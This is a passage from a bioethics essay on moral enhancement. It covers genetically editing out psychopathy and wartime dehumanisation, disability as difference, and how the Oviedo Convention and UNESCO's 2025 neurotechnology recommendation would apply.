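Lewis's worry is least comfortable when the change looks like a good idea, as it does in a thought experiment about psychopathy. The experiment assumes that between 2% and 4% of people are psychopaths, who have little empathy or remorse, and that the cause is mostly genetic. It also assumes that doctors could edit a newborn's genes so that the child would grow up with an ordinary conscience. In reality, psychopathy comes in degrees, and upbringing probably affects how dangerous a psychopath becomes.

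Most people would want to use the treatment, but many psychopaths would not, because they see a conscience as a handicap. They also wouldn't want everyone to be like them, since they do best among people who trust easily. No compromise would satisfy both groups, but the majority could end psychopathy in a few generations without killing or imprisoning anyone.

Doing so would also change later decisions on other subjects. For example, 1,000 people, 30 of them psychopaths, might vote on whether employers may demand genetic tests. If all 30 vote against and the other 970 split 490 to 480 in favour, the proposal fails by 510 votes to 490. If the 30 had ordinary consciences and split like everyone else, it would pass by about 505 to 495. An AI that served human values by adding up people's preferences would change its answer too. This is the changing-target problem again, except that the target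 changes because the dissenters were never born, not because anyone changed their mind.

Losing these particular votes hardly seems a great loss, since psychopaths might oppose the tests only because they had something to hide. But the same procedure would work against any unpopular minority. Suppose each generation edited out the 3% of people whose values it found most objectionable. After 23 generations, the kinds of people who remained would have made up less than half of the original population (0.97²³ ≈ 49.6%), even though each edit could have had the support of 97% of the people alive at the time.

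Habermas's test of presumed consent doesn't help here, because the child would probably be glad to be the way they are, with or without a conscience. The safety of other people is a better justification. Societies imprison violent criminals for the same reason, but it requires evidence of harm. Some psychologists think that psychopaths who had loving childhoods often become surgeons, salespeople or special forces soldiers, and that they may be unscrupulous but are rarely violent. If so, better childhoods would prevent some of the harm without removing anyone's point of view.

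Even if that were not enough, the edit could still be right. Most people's reasons for wanting it do not depend on disliking psychopaths' opinions, because victims of violence have a claim to protection whatever their attackers think. This defence would not cover an edit aimed at people whose opinions were merely strange.

### Editing out the capacity to dehumanise enemies

In wartime, people often come to see the enemy as less than human, which makes killing easier. If geneticists could remove the capacity to see people this way, soldiers in every war might feel as they do in the first weeks of a civil war, when their enemies are still their neighbours. Hardly anyone would defend this capacity on its merits, and removing it from everyone would not single out a minority.

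But the plan fails if one country keeps the capacity. Its soldiers would kill more readily, so it would tend to win as long as people did the fighting. To prevent this, some authority would have to be able to inspect and edit everyone on Earth, and the planners would then have all the power that Lewis feared.

A conditional version avoids the problem. People would keep the capacity to dehumanise others, but it would switch on only after clear evidence that another group had already dehumanised them or someone else. If everyone had this version, nobody would dehumanise others first, so it would never switch on. Edited people facing an unedited enemy would be only slightly slower to prepare for war. A country would gain little by keeping the old version, so nobody would need to police the whole world.

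The difficulty is the evidence. Governments at war already tell their citizens that the enemy started it and regards them as vermin. Suppose that 100 pairs of rival countries each have a 1% chance per year of a false report that people believe. The chance of at least one such report somewhere is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A single false alarm could also spread. The group that reacted by mistake would be dehumanising its rival, so the rival and its allies would have real evidence to react to. Geneticists could design the capacity to require stronger evidence before it switched on, or to fade unless new evidence arrived, but either change would give an actual aggressor more time.

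So the conditional edit might prevent some wars, particularly those that begin with unprovoked contempt, but it would not end war. It would also leave the descendants of everyone involved with a level of suspicion that somebody else had set. Parents pass on suspicions too, but the children of people who hated the French or the Germans have often lost that hatred by visiting France or Germany, whereas travel would not change an inherited trigger.

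### When a difference counts as a flaw

Psychopathy and contempt for enemies can get other people killed, but many of the traits that doctors and parents call flaws harm nobody else. Disabled writers have long objected to calling such traits flaws. For a woman in a wheelchair, the main problem may be stairs where architects could have built ramps. If so, it makes more sense to change the building than her body.

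The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes goes further in *The Minority Body* (2016), arguing that physical disability, like being gay, makes people different but does not by itself make them worse off. A disability can still deprive someone of particular goods, and some people would be better off without theirs. But men also miss out on a good, the experience of pregnancy, and few people consider being male a defect. Many disabled people also say they value their lives as they are, and Barnes thinks others dismiss this testimony too quickly.

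One objection is that disabled people may have adapted to a bad situation. That happens, but everyone adapts to the body they have, including people who can't imagine being happy without hearing or sight. A harder objection is that if deafness were only a difference, deafening a hearing baby would seem no worse than curing a deaf one. Barnes answers that it is usually wrong to change someone else's body drastically in either direction. This is a good answer for a baby, but a weaker one for parents choosing between embryos, because that choice doesn't interrupt anyone's life.

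Adrienne Asch, a bioethicist who was blind, criticised parents who select against disability for letting a single trait stand in for a whole child. In a related argument, the International Theological Commission regards dependence and vulnerability as part of every human life, not only disabled people's, and holds that disability can also be an occasion for wisdom and beauty. That is easier to accept from someone describing their own life than as advice to a person in constant pain, and the Commission admits that the subject is sensitive.

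The number of deaf people also affects what it is like to be deaf. A region with 500 deaf children can support a school that teaches in sign language. If most parents chose hearing children and only 20 deaf children remained, the school would probably close, and those 20 would be worse off although nobody had done anything to them. The parents' choices would together have caused this harm, even if each parent had acted out of kindness.

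These arguments don't protect every trait that somebody calls a difference, since a psychopath could make the same claim, and so could Daniel. Daniel's rages harm his children, and no accommodation would prevent that. When the person with a trait bears most of the harm, their own view should count for much more. When other people could remove the harm by building or behaving differently, they should have to explain why they would rather change the person.

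### What the law forbids and what UNESCO advises

The Oviedo Convention, a treaty on human rights and medicine that opened for signature in 1997, restricts changes to the human genome. Article 13, reprinted in the Council of Europe's *Conclusions of the re-examination process of Article 13*, allows such changes only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if the aim is not to change the genome of any descendants. According to the Council of Europe's *Genome editing technologies*, the article addresses worries about both genetic enhancement and inherited changes.

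After gene editing improved, a Council of Europe committee reviewed the article and decided in 2021 not to amend it. In 2022 the committee clarified that the limits apply to research too, that nobody may use edited embryos, eggs or sperm to have children, and that accepted medical standards determine what counts as a disease. Envy is not a disease by those standards, so Hannah's doctors would not have been allowed to edit it out of her genes. The conditional edit against dehumanising enemies would not be allowed for the same reason. Psychopathy is less clear, because doctors recognise some antisocial personality disorders. But the article forbids any edit that psychopaths' children would inherit, whatever the diagnosis.

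The treaty binds only the countries that have ratified it. The Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025) lists 31 of them, including France, Spain and Switzerland. Six others, including Italy, Poland and Sweden, have signed but not ratified it, and Germany and the United Kingdom have done neither. The *Convention on human rights and biomedicine* entry in the Dutch government's treaty database also lists 31. The most recent is Armenia, where the treaty took effect in February 2026. The Council of Europe's *Strategic Plan for Human Rights in Biomedicine and Health (2026-2030)* (2025) includes a review of how countries apply the treaty, to mark its thirtieth anniversary in 2027.

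UNESCO adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology in November 2025. It covers devices and procedures that interact with the nervous system, from headbands that record brain activity to the electrodes used in deep brain stimulation. According to summaries by UNESCO's national commissions, governments should not allow anyone to use such technology for social control or to force people to conform, nobody should use it on healthy children merely to improve their performance, and workers should be free to refuse it. A compulsory God Machine would go against this advice.

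Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* reports that, under the UNESCO recommendation, governments should prohibit any direct or indirect pressure to use neurotechnology for enhancement, as well as enhancement uses that undermine human dignity, identity or equal opportunity. The recommendation is not legally binding. Its reference to identity could cover almost any enhancement if it means narrative identity (a person's own story of who they are), but almost none if it means numerical identity (being the same person over time).

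Neither text would apply much to an ordinary pill. If Daniel's doctor prescribed a drug for his temper, it would not alter his genome or involve a device, so he would have to rely on the usual rules about medicines and consent. Those rules would not necessarily protect him from an employer who hinted that calmer men get promoted.
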